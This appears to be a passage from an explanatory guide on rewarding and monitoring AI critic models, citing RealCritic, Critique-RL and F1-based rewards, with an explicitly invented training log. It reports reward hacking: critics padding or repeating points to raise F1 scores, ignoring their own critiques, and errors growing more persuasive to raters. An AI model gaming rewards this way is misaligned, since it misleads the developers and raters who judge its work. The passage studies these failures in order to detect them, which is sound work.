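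A developer can also grade finished critics this way. For *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), graduate students examined critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. In 26% of cases, the critique was right about whether the solution was correct but was still poor, for example because it blamed the wrong step. RealCritic therefore has each critic write a corrected solution and checks whether the final answer is right. Half of the original solutions are correct, so a critic that changes nothing scores about 50%. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 55.1% on average but only 30.5% on a set of hard science questions, where it changed many correct solutions into wrong ones.

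A useless critique can earn this reward because a strong reviser may fix the work whatever the critique says. Suppose the reviser succeeds 80% of the time with a useless critique and 84% with a good one. If each critique gets one revision, the good critique earns a higher reward 16.8% of the time and a lower one 12.8% of the time, so training mostly rewards luck. Using more revisions per critique or a weaker reviser helps. A developer can measure the problem by giving the reviser a critique of some other work and seeing how often it still succeeds.

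The loophole is easier to exploit when the critic also writes the revision, as in RealCritic, because it can ignore its own critique and solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues designed a check in which another model looks for critics that solve the problem before criticising the solution. People reviewed a sample of 100 critiques by hand and found that 98% followed the required format, but this doesn't prove that the corrections depended on the critiques.

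*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the reviser matters in writing tasks. Larger critics wrote critiques that an AI judge rated higher, but the revisions improved little on average. The same critiques led to much greater improvement when the reviser was larger. The researchers therefore had a judge read the original, the critique and the revision, and assess whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect improved. A critic with 8 billion parameters, trained on this score, did better than a critic with 120 billion parameters that had not been trained on it.

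That makes it harder to earn credit for someone else's work, but nitpicks could still score well. A missing heading is a real weakness, any reviser can add one, and the text is then better in that respect. The judge is supposed to consider importance too, so the protection against nitpicks depends on how well the judge can tell which weaknesses matter.

Revision rewards also contain a value of c, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, compared three rewards on mathematics problems with known answers:

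| What happens to the answer | Final answer | Change | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, stays right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the "final answer" and "change" rewards, the penalty for spoiling a right answer is as large as the reward for fixing a wrong one. Critics trained on them became too conservative and left many errors in place. With the "correction" reward, that penalty is only a fifth as large, and the critic trained on it became too aggressive.

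All three rewards failed to teach the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers therefore trained it first on its verdicts alone, and then on verdicts and revised answers together. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reviser got 45.7% right without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained only on revisions, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The revision-only critic's verdicts were correct 71.4% of the time, and the two-stage critic's 85.2%. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both correct verdicts and better revisions.

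Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts requires known answers, and a correct verdict is useless if it persuades nobody. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a critic that was rewarded for convincing an AI judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or tended not to change its verdict.

### Rewarding critiques that match human ones

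Another approach is to reward a critic for raising the same points as a person. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, applied this approach to models that critique two answers and then choose the better one. A model can choose correctly half the time by guessing, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the critique is sound. Even strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques in about a quarter to a third of the cases where they chose correctly.

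The researchers had an AI model extract the main points, excluding nitpicks, from the human critique and the AI critic's. They measured the overlap with an F1 score, counting a point from the AI critic as correct only if it matched one in the human critique. A correct choice earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus if F1 exceeded 0.5, while a wrong choice earned nothing, however good the critique.

Using GPT-5 mini to compare main points correctly classified 85.7% of 49 labelled critiques as good or bad. Asking the same model directly whether a critique was correct worked for only 49.0%. The bonus also improved training modestly, raising average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match its separate benchmark results.) In a coding test, 87.2% of the programs another model revised using the critiques were correct, compared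 with 82.3% when the critic was trained without the bonus.

The researchers found that the model gamed the reward in two ways. When they rewarded recall alone, it wrote far too many points, since an extra guess could only help. F1 worked at first, but in long training runs the model began to repeat the same point. Its critiques grew longer and the bonus rose while its choices got worse. The researchers then instructed the comparison model to look for repetition.

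F1 can reward a critic for guesses that probably won't match the human critique. If the critic makes k claims, the human critique contains r, and m of the critic's claims match, then F1 = 2m/(k + r). Adding a claim raises F1 on average if its chance of matching exceeds F1/2. A critic with an F1 of 0.5 therefore gains from any guess with more than a 25% chance of matching.

F1 also penalizes true claims that the person didn't make. In the study of papers from Nature and its sister journals, a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the first reviewer's points. A critic rewarded for matching one reviewer of a scientific paper would therefore learn to leave out many real faults. The method works better for short answers, where people are more likely to agree on the main point.

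Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained a grader to predict the reward for answers without them. A fixed grader became less accurate as the critic changed during training, but one that they kept updating with new critiques stayed accurate.

### Checks to run during training

Any of these rewards can stop tracking accuracy, so developers need measurements that aren't part of the reward. At regular intervals, they can pad some of the latest critiques and see whether the grader's score rises. They can run the critic on clean documents and count its false claims, and run it on documents with newly planted errors and count how many it finds. They can also ask human raters who didn't supply the training data whether they prefer the current critic to the version from before this training.

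An invented training log shows what to look for. Each check uses 200 documents with one planted error and 200 clean ones.

| Training step | Raters prefer it to the starting critic | Planted errors found | False claims per clean document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% | 0.6 |
| 200 | 61% | 52% | 0.6 |
| 400 | 68% | 55% | 0.9 |
| 600 | 74% | 54% | 1.7 |

Up to step 200, the preference rate and accuracy both improve. Between steps 200 and 400, the critic finds 0.03 more errors per faulty document but makes 0.3 more false claims per clean document. At 10 points per error found, the gain is worth 0.3 points per faulty document. If the two kinds of document are equally common, the change is worthwhile only if c, the penalty per false claim, is below 1 point. With 200 documents, the gain in errors found could easily be due to chance. By step 600, only the preference rate is still improving,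 so the developer should go back to an earlier version.

The raters need checking too, since Wen and colleagues found that training a model made people accept more of its wrong answers. A developer can give raters a sample of the critic's claims that experts have found false, and record the share they accept. If that share rises during training, the critic's mistakes are becoming more convincing.

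These checks catch only the problems somebody has thought to measure. To look for others, a developer can compare critiques that get high rewards with those that get low rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) has a language model do this during training. The model looks for serious flaws that appear in the high-scoring outputs but not in the low-scoring ones, and the developers add penalties for them. The model can return an empty list, which reduces the risk of penalising good work.

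When developers add a check to the reward, or use it to pick the best of hundreds of training runs, they optimize the critic for that check, and a high score on it may no longer reflect accuracy. They should therefore keep some planted errors and clean documents unused until the final evaluation.
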